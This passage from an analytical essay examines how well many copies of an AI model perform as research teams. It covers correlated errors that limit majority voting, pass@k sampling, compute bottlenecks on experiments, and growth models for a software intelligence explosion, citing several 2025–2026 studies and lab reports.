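A firm cannot work out how accurate a vote will be from the effective number alone. Suppose that every copy repeats one copy's answer on a random 30 per cent of questions, and that the copies answer independently on the rest. The correlation is again 0.3, but a majority vote among many copies would be right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent in the first example. The vote does worse in the first example because the shared errors fall on particular questions, where most copies are wrong.

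### Thirty copies on the same question

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimated the effective number for teams of 1 to 30 agents. They mainly used small models with seven or eight billion parameters. The teams answered difficult multiple-choice exam questions, graduate-level science questions with four options, and hard arithmetic problems that required a number. Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice, under one of three conditions:

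- In the debate condition, it saw the other agents' answers.
- In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer.
- In the noise condition, it saw answers that other agents had given to unrelated questions.

The main measure was the variety of answers, which is 1 if all agents agree and 30 if all 30 give different answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna assumed that the correlation in a team of N agents is c · N^(−θ), which gives

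N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1) · N^(−θ))

The exponent θ was originally written as β, but is renamed here to avoid confusion with the difficulty exponent. If θ is 0, the effective number can't exceed 1/c. If θ is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but ever more slowly. If θ is 1 or more, it eventually grows in proportion to the team's size.

No team's effective number came close to growing in proportion to its size. On the multiple-choice questions, θ was about 0 in every condition, and 30 agents running on the main model had an effective number between 1.1 and 1.8. On arithmetic, the effective number for debating teams also levelled off, at about 1.8. Teams in the self-correction and noise conditions reached about 6, with θ at roughly 0.25, so doubling a large team would increase its effective number by about 19 per cent.

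The figure of 6 is too high, because agents that give six different wrong numbers add variety but no information about the right one. On arithmetic, the correlation between agents in whether they answered correctly was 0.69 after self-correction and 0.91 after debate, so 30 agents were worth 1.4 and 1.1 independent agents respectively. The teams' accuracy rose from 10 per cent before any revision to 28 per cent after self-correction and 26 per cent after debate, so seeing other agents' answers did not help more than reconsidering alone.

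After debate, all 30 agents chose the same wrong answer on 48 per cent of the science questions, compared with 11 per cent in the noise condition.

The agents' answers overlapped before they communicated, so debate is not the main cause. In the first round, the correlation between their answers was 0.97 on the exam questions and 0.51 on arithmetic. Debate raised the arithmetic correlation to 0.78. A larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, had even lower ceilings after debate. The experiments used a setting that makes a model's answers fairly predictable, and more randomness would probably have produced more variety.

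Larger teams can also become less accurate. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had up to eight copies of a model discuss questions in turn before the first agent gave a final answer. With a 72-billion-parameter model, accuracy on abstract algebra rose from 61 per cent with two agents to 73 per cent with four, then fell to 65 per cent with eight. The researchers padded all the conversations to the same length, so longer texts do not explain the fall. They call the pattern an inverted U and attribute it to coordination overhead. But each figure comes from 17 questions that the team answered three times, so the fall from 73 to 65 per cent is a difference of four answers out of 51. With models of seven and eight billion parameters, accuracy only fell as teams grew.

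### Models from different companies

Models from different companies also make overlapping mistakes, so a firm that combined them would not avoid all shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random wrong choices would have matched a third of the time. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

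In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, hardly more than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. Kohli calculates that the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time if the models' errors had been independent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness barely changed the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it.

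Kohli also estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models. The comparison favours people, because the study defines the right answer as the one that most of 100 people chose, so most people can never be wrong about the same question.

Newer models make fewer errors, but their errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On the same test, the errors of leading models from different companies overlapped about as much as those of three of Google's Gemini models.

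Some of this overlap may come from flaws in the tests. If an answer key is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same mistake, and these false errors make up a larger share of the total when a model makes few real ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible explanation, alongside misconceptions that models pick up from similar training data.

A majority vote can pick a wrong answer even when some of the models give the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

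### When one right answer is enough

A firm that can check answers automatically does not need a majority vote. It can run copies until one produces an answer that passes, as Lean allowed the agents in the Fermat project to do. In the example with tempting questions, ten copies produce at least one right answer to 97 per cent of the questions, while even a very large vote gets only 67 per cent right.

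If a copy solves a particular problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k copies solves it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The average of this over all problems is the group's coverage, or pass@k. Each further attempt adds less, because the first attempts solve most of the easy problems and leave those where p is small. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) also considers problems where p is zero, which no number of attempts will solve.

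In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small Llama model solved 82.9 per cent of school competition mathematics problems at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4 per cent in 10,000. On average, each tenfold increase in attempts reduced the share of unsolved problems by a factor of about 3.3. But when the researchers selected one answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest rise in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

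The same gap appears in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), where going from 8 attempts to 16 raised coverage from 60 to 69 per cent but left the accuracy of the selected answer at 38 per cent. Strong models also benefit from additional attempts. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-development tasks on its first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. If each attempt had had an independent 11-in-29 chance of success on every task, the model would have solved about 22 within three attempts. It solved fewer because the copies tended to fail on the same tasks.

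How much further attempts help therefore depends on the quality of the check. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), a small model proposed several actions at each step of a computer task, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol chose among them. The success rate was 65 per cent with four proposals and 68 per cent with eight.

An imperfect check can let wrong answers through, a limit that *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines. Suppose a copy has a 1 per cent chance of writing a correct program, and the firm's tests also pass 2 per cent of incorrect ones. Then only about a third of the programs that pass are correct. Running more copies produces more programs that pass, but the same share will be wrong.

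### How runs of one agent get stuck

Long research tasks may have no single right answer, but a firm can still score each attempt. In *Fork-and-Flush*, a Microsoft Research study, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 13 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly and locating the source of groundwater pollution. Some runs lasted several days. On one programming problem, eight runs with the same model and starting point reached best scores between 68 and 100, and large gaps remained even after the agents used much more computing power.

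To find out why, the researchers had a language model judge which of the agents' programs took similar approaches, and mapped the programs by similarity. The programs from each run tended to stay in one small region of the map, which the researchers call an idea basin. The agents kept refining an early idea and seldom tried a different one.

The remedy was to interrupt each run at one third and two thirds of its budget and start four branches each time. Every branch kept the agent's files but began with an empty conversation, so that earlier reasoning would influence it less. After a short trial, the branch with the best score continued and the others stopped.

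On a scale normalised for each problem, this method scored 0.78 on average. With the same total budget, one uninterrupted run scored 0.47, and the best of four shorter independent runs scored 0.54. The method's average was 66 per cent higher than the single run's, but the solutions themselves were not 66 per cent better. On the shape-packing problem, for example, the average score rose only from 88.6 to 94.4.

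Clearing the conversation and branching both helped. On 11 of the problems, single runs scored 0.45. Clearing alone raised the score to 0.55, branching alone to 0.57, and the two together to 0.71. But a fresh context does not guarantee a new idea. In one shape-packing run, three of four fresh branches stayed with the old approach. The firm therefore needs several branches and a reliable score for choosing among them.

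These runs differed widely, even though copies in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments gave nearly identical answers to exam questions. Difficulty may explain part of the contrast. When Cai and colleagues gave three small models logic puzzles of increasing size, the runs varied most where a model performed about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional program, and little on puzzles that were easy or much too hard. Task length probably matters too, because an agent that makes hundreds of decisions has many chances to diverge from another copy.

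### Making copies differ

Mixing models helps most when they are about equally accurate. In experiments with small models of similar size, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. Giving agents different personas also raised the accuracy of their votes by about 1 to 6 percentage points on two of the tests.

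Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. On one test, where the leading models were far more accurate than the weaker ones, the mixed group's vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, but a group of only GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3 per cent of the time. On a second test, where the leading models had little advantage, the mixed group was the most accurate. Adding models whose errors are more independent helps little if those models make too many errors.

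Varied training has shown less promise so far. Hossain and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in their random starting conditions, and adding the second version to a group raised the group's effective number by just 0.11. Training can also narrow what a model tries. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, can make a single attempt more likely to succeed while reducing the number of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts.

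Trammell expects AI teams to become more cognitively diverse than human ones, because people can reshape a neural network far more easily than a brain. A firm could train each copy further on different material, or let each copy keep learning from its own experience. The overlap among today's models is only weak evidence against this, since their developers were all trying to build the most capable model, not one that differed from the others. But nobody has yet shown that such training produces large groups of copies whose errors are independent.

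The firm would also need a great deal of variety. For 1,000 copies to be worth 500 independent ones, the correlation between their errors would have to fall to about 0.001, compared with 0.39 for Kohli's nine models. The firm would also lose some of the savings from copying, because it would have to train and test many versions instead of duplicating one file. It needs much less variety for work it can check, because a single copy with a different approach may be enough to find the answer.

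## Experiments and computing power as limits on copied AI researchers

A copied AI researcher with a new idea for improving AI usually has to test it by training a model with the new method and comparing it with one trained the old way. These experiments need chips, and so do the copies. If a laboratory runs more copies on the chips it already has, it gets more thinking done but can run fewer experiments.

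Ho and Whitfill estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that leading AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing power and a third on researchers. In a competitive market, these shares equal the output elasticities of the two inputs. Suppose that a laboratory's research output is proportional to E^(2/3) · T^(1/3), where E is the number of chips running experiments and T is the number running copies of an AI researcher, which do all the thinking. If the laboratory has 900 chips, output is highest with 600 for experiments and 300 for copies. If it then doubles the copies, only 300 chips remain for experiments, and output falls by 21 per cent. If it instead adds 300 chips for the new copies, output rises by only 26 per cent.

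This example uses the Cobb-Douglas form, in which enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more hardware, doubt that thinking can do this. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) summarises their case. They argue that researchers cannot predict which methods will succeed, so they have to try them. Copies can make better use of each experiment, but only up to a point. Progress then slows because ideas get harder to find and each discovery takes more experiments than the last.

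AI copies already take up a growing share of OpenAI's research computing power. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's July 2026 statement that the share used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. OpenAI evidently valued the extra copies more than other uses of that computing power, at least at that level.

### Two estimates from the same four companies

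In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year, and assumed that people did all the thinking in that period.

Their method relies on prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so a company that can easily substitute one for the other should now use far more computing power per employee. If companies minimise their costs, then

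ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where K is computing power for research, H is the number of staff, w is average pay and r is the price of a unit of computing power. When computing power gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to pay, companies use about σ per cent more of it per employee.

This equation gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a company would use six times as much computing power per employee if the price of computing power halved relative to wages. Thinking could also replace experiments fairly easily at that value.

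But a small experiment that was informative in 2016 may reveal little about today's much larger models. In a second specification, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. They assumed this number was proportional to research computing power divided by the computing power used for training. This specification gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

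The same history can support both conclusions. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, while a company's staff grows tenfold and both its research computing power and the size of its training runs grow 10,000-fold. Computing power per employee has risen 1,000-fold in response to a tenfold fall in its relative price, which implies a σ of 3. But the company can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, so each employee has a tenth as many. Each experiment costs 1,000 times more relative to pay, because it needs 10,000 times as much computing power at a tenth of the price. A tenfold fall in experiments per employee in response to a 1,000-fold price rise implies a σ of one third.

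The first estimate falls to 1.49 if Whitfill and Wu use only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 if they calculate the price of computing power differently. The latter is below the threshold of 1, but only by about one standard error. The second estimate never rises above 0.13 in their checks. Companies may also have bought more computing power because larger models worked better, not because chips got cheaper, in which case the equation would wrongly attribute the purchases to price. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

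### How much computing power goes to experiments

Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that companies always use a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That ratio matches figures cited by Epoch AI, in which OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research. Epoch AI does not know how OpenAI separates the two, so it combined them. It also added $1 billion for research costs that OpenAI had spread over several years, for a total of $5 billion.

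Only about a tenth of this total paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI and, for two much smaller Chinese companies, 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. OpenAI therefore spent about nine dollars on other research and development for every dollar it spent on final runs, compared with the 33 cents that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual calculations than of spending, because chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

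A wrong ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the ratio had changed over time, because a constant ratio affects only the constant in the equation. If the research computing power of the company in the example had grown 100,000-fold instead of 10,000-fold, the first method would give a σ of 4 and the second a σ of 0. If it had grown only 1,000-fold, the first would give 2 and the second 2/3.

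The ratio of a company's research computing power to the computing power needed to train a frontier model seems to change. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot, because it in effect assumes each company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year.

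The assumption can also bias the second equation's estimate of σ. That equation controls for training computing power, and the research figures are a third of the training figures, so any error in the training figures appears on both sides. Such errors can push the estimate down even if thinking is a good substitute for experiments. The estimate near zero is therefore weaker evidence for a bottleneck than its small standard error suggests.

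### Fewer, smaller and cheaper experiments

Forethought applies the CES function to AI research, giving equal weight to thinking and computing power. The table shows how much faster progress would be if the amount of thinking grew while computing power stayed fixed.

| σ | Pace with 1,000 times the thinking | Pace with 100,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
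| 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 316 | none |

If σ were about 0.7, the top of Oberfield and Raval's range for American manufacturing, even unlimited thinking would make progress less than six times faster. Forethought judges, partly from conversations with AI researchers, that a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold is implausible for AI research and that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a thousandfold increase in thinking would make progress 10 to 32 times faster, so a bottleneck would matter much more in the later stages of an acceleration than at the start.

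Forethought gives several reasons for its optimism. Copies could design experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. They could also test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones. If they make training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

Sceptics reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. Better algorithms make these experiments and the final training run more efficient by the same factor, so a laboratory can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Forethought answers that the world's capacity for such experiments shrank over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is weaker evidence about any single company, which may have kept spending the same share of a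 growing budget on fairly large experiments.

Small tests may also miss the most valuable ideas. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports University of Chicago research finding that the algorithms that improve large models most also need the most computing power to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar evidence from Gundlach and co-authors, who estimate that training methods improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. With fixed hardware, they might look for different methods.

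Some improvements, such as changes that make a finished model run faster, need little computing power to test. Learning whether a new training method works at full scale, however, may cost millions of dollars. Forethought expects laboratories to concentrate on whichever kind of research computing power limits least. But some improvements that are easy to test offer limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues note that software already running at half its maximum efficiency can only double in speed.

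Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite these bottlenecks. It defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) within a year, without more hardware. In practice, hardware is growing too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

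### What a larger budget buys

In *Expenditure horizon* (July 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured how much progress agents make as they spend more. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human researchers would improve something by the same amount. The agent is a better investment than people only below that budget.

METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two leading contestants and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that people now need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to cut the time by another 1 per cent.

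METR then had agents running on six models try to beat a record from March 2026. Each had 32 chips and a budget of up to $10,000. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not speed up training, and their apparent gains were random variation in training times. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and those on GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent faster, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300 respectively.

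Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have led to much larger improvements. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them new combinations of the same few settings. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." In this contest, the agents seem to have run out of good ideas before they ran out of computing power.

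Even if an agent achieves more than a person on a budget of $1,000, two agents with $1,000 each may not achieve twice as much as one. METR compares improvements to apples on a tree. If agents can reach only the lower branches, the first agent leaves no apples there for the second. METR did not test this by running several copies side by side, but the explanation fits the slowing progress of its single agents.

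The dollar figures are rough. If a 1 per cent improvement cost people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. METR did not measure what people and agents could achieve together. A training run in the contest takes less than two minutes, so experiments need far less computing power than at the frontier, where a shortage of it may matter more.

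A firm can also give each new agent its own equipment. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave every coding agent its own two-armed robot and computing power. Fleets of one, four or eight agents had to learn to control the robots, and agents could copy successful methods from one another. One agent took about five hours to learn to push a T-shaped block into place, and eight took about two hours. Learning to insert a pin into a narrow hole took one agent more than an hour and a half and eight agents about 40 minutes.

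Eight times as many agents and robots made the research only about two and a half times faster. On the block task, the larger fleet used 16 robot-hours, compared with five for the smaller one. A shortage of robots cannot explain the lost efficiency, because on the pin task each robot was used less of the time in larger fleets. Agents spent more time summarising one another's work, and total token use grew faster than the number of agents. Some steps probably also had to happen in order. The comparison covers only the time to reach a fixed target, so larger fleets might still find better methods eventually.

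### What the laboratories report

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Their success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. These rates do not measure how much sooner the research is finished. If the next experiment has to wait a week for chips, saving a researcher three hours hardly speeds up the research.

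Researchers at Anthropic estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues consider this estimate very likely too high. Even if it were accurate, it would measure people's output on their own tasks, not the pace of AI progress.

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in AI progress, although AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code. Its index of model capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, and the laboratory attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and organisational investment. This fits the view that thinking is not the main bottleneck, but a steady index could also mean that AI's help was making up for ideas getting harder to find. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI's help in building its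 successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may refer to different models, and neither separates the effect of more copies from that of better ones.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a laboratory may use far more computing power to discover an algorithm than to train the model that uses it. But the importance of computing power does not show how much a laboratory would gain from adding copies of an AI researcher while running the same number of experiments.

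Ho and Whitfill propose estimating σ by giving researchers randomly chosen budgets of computing power and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of researchers, which would be cheaper. An even cheaper option is for laboratories to ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If the managers expected little from doubling either one alone but a great deal from doubling both, that would point to a low σ.

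## How duplicated research changes the condition for explosive growth

Better software lets a laboratory run more copies of an AI worker on the chips it already has, and those copies can then improve the software again. This feedback keeps speeding up progress only if the additional copies more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. Duplicated research weakens the feedback, because twice as many copies make fewer than twice as many discoveries.

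The idea production function, dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β), gives the exact condition. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, which then grows at a rate of δ · R^λ · A^(−β). Now suppose that AI copies do all the research and that research effort rises with A^η. If software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many copies, η is 1. Substituting R = c · A^η, where c depends on how many chips the laboratory has, gives

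growth rate of A = δ · c^λ · A^(λη − β)

There are three possible outcomes:

- If λη is greater than β, growth keeps accelerating, and A reaches infinity in finite time.
- If λη equals β, A grows at a constant rate.
- If λη is less than β, growth slows down, although the software keeps improving.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λη) because there are more copies, and divides it by 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λη) times as long as the one before.

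Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers its efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two copies. The next doubling takes more papers, but more copies are writing them. The last column of the table adds duplicated research to this example. When λ is 0.5, four copies make only as much progress as two would if no research were duplicated.

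| Papers needed for each doubling, relative to the one before | Months for the first four doublings, no duplication | Months for the first four doublings, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 2, 4.2, 9, 19 |
| 2 times | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 |
| 1.5 times | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 2, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 |

In the last row, efficiency would become infinite after eight months without duplication. With duplication, progress slows down instead.

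### Why a lower λ can leave the threshold unchanged

In the table, β stays the same when λ changes. But growth data determine only the ratio r = λ/β, so anyone who assumes a lower λ must infer a proportionally lower β from the same data. When η = 1, the condition for explosive growth is r > 1, whichever λ one assumes.

A low λ therefore does not by itself make an explosion less likely. What matters is whether AI copies duplicate one another's work more than the researchers in the data did. If they do, r for the copies is lower than the historical estimate:

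r for copies = historical r · (λ for copies / λ for past researchers)

For example, suppose the historical r is 1.2, and λ is 0.5 for people but 0.4 for copies. Then r for copies is 0.96, and growth slows down.

λ could be higher or lower for AI workers than it has been historically. Copies with identical weights tend to choose the same ideas, as when three workers all built the same text-decoding feature, but a single owner can assign them different experiments. Adding researchers also tends to lower λ. In the example with 100 ideas, it fell from 0.95 with ten researchers to 0.58 with 100. If automation multiplies research effort a thousandfold, the condition for explosive growth depends on λ at the new scale, which could be well below its historical value unless better software also opens up many new questions.

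### The jump when AI takes over

λ has a much larger effect on what happens immediately after automation. Suppose AI copies suddenly supply 1,000 times as much research effort as people did. The pace of progress then rises 1,000-fold if λ is 1, 178-fold if it is 0.75 and 16-fold if it is 0.4. Forethought estimates that AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months. After the jump, the next doubling would take roughly four hours, one day or 12 days respectively. Four hours is hard to believe, since many single experiments take longer.

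Forethought's rough guess is that automation would shorten the doubling time to a month or two, three to six times faster than now. A thousandfold increase in research effort would produce this speedup if λ were between about 0.16 and 0.26, a range that includes the average of 0.2 in Sequeira and Neves's survey of earlier estimates.

λ also affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down afterwards. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last with λ at 1, but 79 per cent as long with λ at 0.5. If r is 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer with λ at 1 and 16 per cent longer with λ at 0.5. For a given r, duplication makes both an explosion and a slowdown more gradual.

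Software can still improve a great deal while progress is slowing. Suppose r is 0.7, λ is 0.4, and research effort jumps 1,000-fold. Software that used to double twice a year would double about 13 times in the first year, a gain of several thousandfold. By the end of that year a doubling would take about two months, still three times faster than before automation. This calculation ignores any shortage of experiments.

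### When experiments stay scarce

Whitfill and Wu derive conditions for an explosion when research needs both thinking and experiments. In their model the number of copies rises in proportion to A, so η is 1, while the computing power for experiments stays the same. In the notation used here, with γ as the weight on computing power, the condition depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs:

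| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) · λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

When σ is above 1, copies can eventually substitute for additional experiments, so the original condition applies. At σ = 1, more copies always help, but only in proportion to the weight on thinking. When σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort. Growth can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes further progress easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. λ drops out of this condition, so reducing duplication would not change whether growth can keep accelerating.

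These conditions apply in the long run, and growth may accelerate for some time before experiments become the limit. They also assume that better algorithms do not let the laboratory run more experiments. If the compute needed for each experiment fell at the same rate as the compute needed for each copy, both inputs would grow in proportion to A, and the condition would be λ > β at any σ. This does happen for experiments on models of a fixed ability but, as sceptics point out, not for experiments close to the size of the largest models.

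### Estimates of r

For the American economy as a whole, r was about 0.27, far below the threshold. Estimates for software are much higher. The table compares the estimate for computer vision that Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden published in 2025 with others.

| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI software in general | none given | 1 to 4 |
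| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Chess is the only case here with a usable separate estimate of λ. That estimate, 0.39, implies a β of about 0.47, so λ would have to be about a fifth higher for progress to accelerate.

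Forethought's range of 1 to 4 is a judgement based on data from several fields. For algorithms in general, for instance, the median efficiency gain was 28 per cent a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7 per cent, which gives an r of 4. Forethought then allowed for improvements that these figures miss, such as new abilities. But all the data come from decades in which computing power was growing, and researchers may have found easy improvements each time larger computers became available. With hardware fixed, Forethought lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2.

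Ho and Whitfill first measured research effort by the number of published papers, which leaves out help from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision. They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and spending. The efficiency of language models had grown about threefold a year, the company's spending on computing power 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. With the two inputs weighted by their shares of cost, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, so r was about 0.96, half the estimate based on papers.

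If σ is 1 and computing power has a weight of two thirds, only a third of each r counts towards the threshold. The central estimates for language models then fall to 0.63 with the first method and 0.32 with the second. Explosive growth would require an r of 3 before this reduction.

### More copies and more capable copies

Calculations based on r alone treat many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli considers this implausible for AI research because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

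Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power can do on tasks that AI has already mastered, and it rises with A^η. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The share that still requires people shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). A software intelligence explosion requires two conditions:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ) · β

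Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The first condition ensures that the supply of AI research grows fast enough, because if only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. The second ensures that people stop being a bottleneck fast enough, since the remaining human tasks would limit progress if only efficiency improved.

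Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives two measures of returns, both of which must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates and concluded that AI software was improving about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew almost 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

Tadepalli measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software. Given how long research tasks take people, each doubling should let AI do about 60 per cent of the work that still required people. If people had to do 20 per cent of research before a doubling, they would have to do only 8 per cent afterwards. The resulting capability returns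 are 3.45.

Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the range of published evidence. The efficiency condition held in 56 per cent of draws, the capability condition in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. Tadepalli says this last figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past.

Both conditions contain λ, so the results depend on copies duplicating one another's work about as much as past researchers did. If λ is 7 per cent lower for copies than for people, the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.995, just below the threshold of 1. The capability returns fall only to 3.2, and would drop below 1 only if λ for copies were less than about 30 per cent of its value for people.

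A log-normal approximation of the efficiency returns reproduces the 56 per cent figure. Under this approximation, the efficiency condition would hold in about 8 per cent of draws if λ were half as high for AI copies as for human researchers, about 31 per cent if it were a quarter lower, and about 75 per cent if it were a quarter higher. No study has compared λ for the two groups closely enough to choose among these cases.

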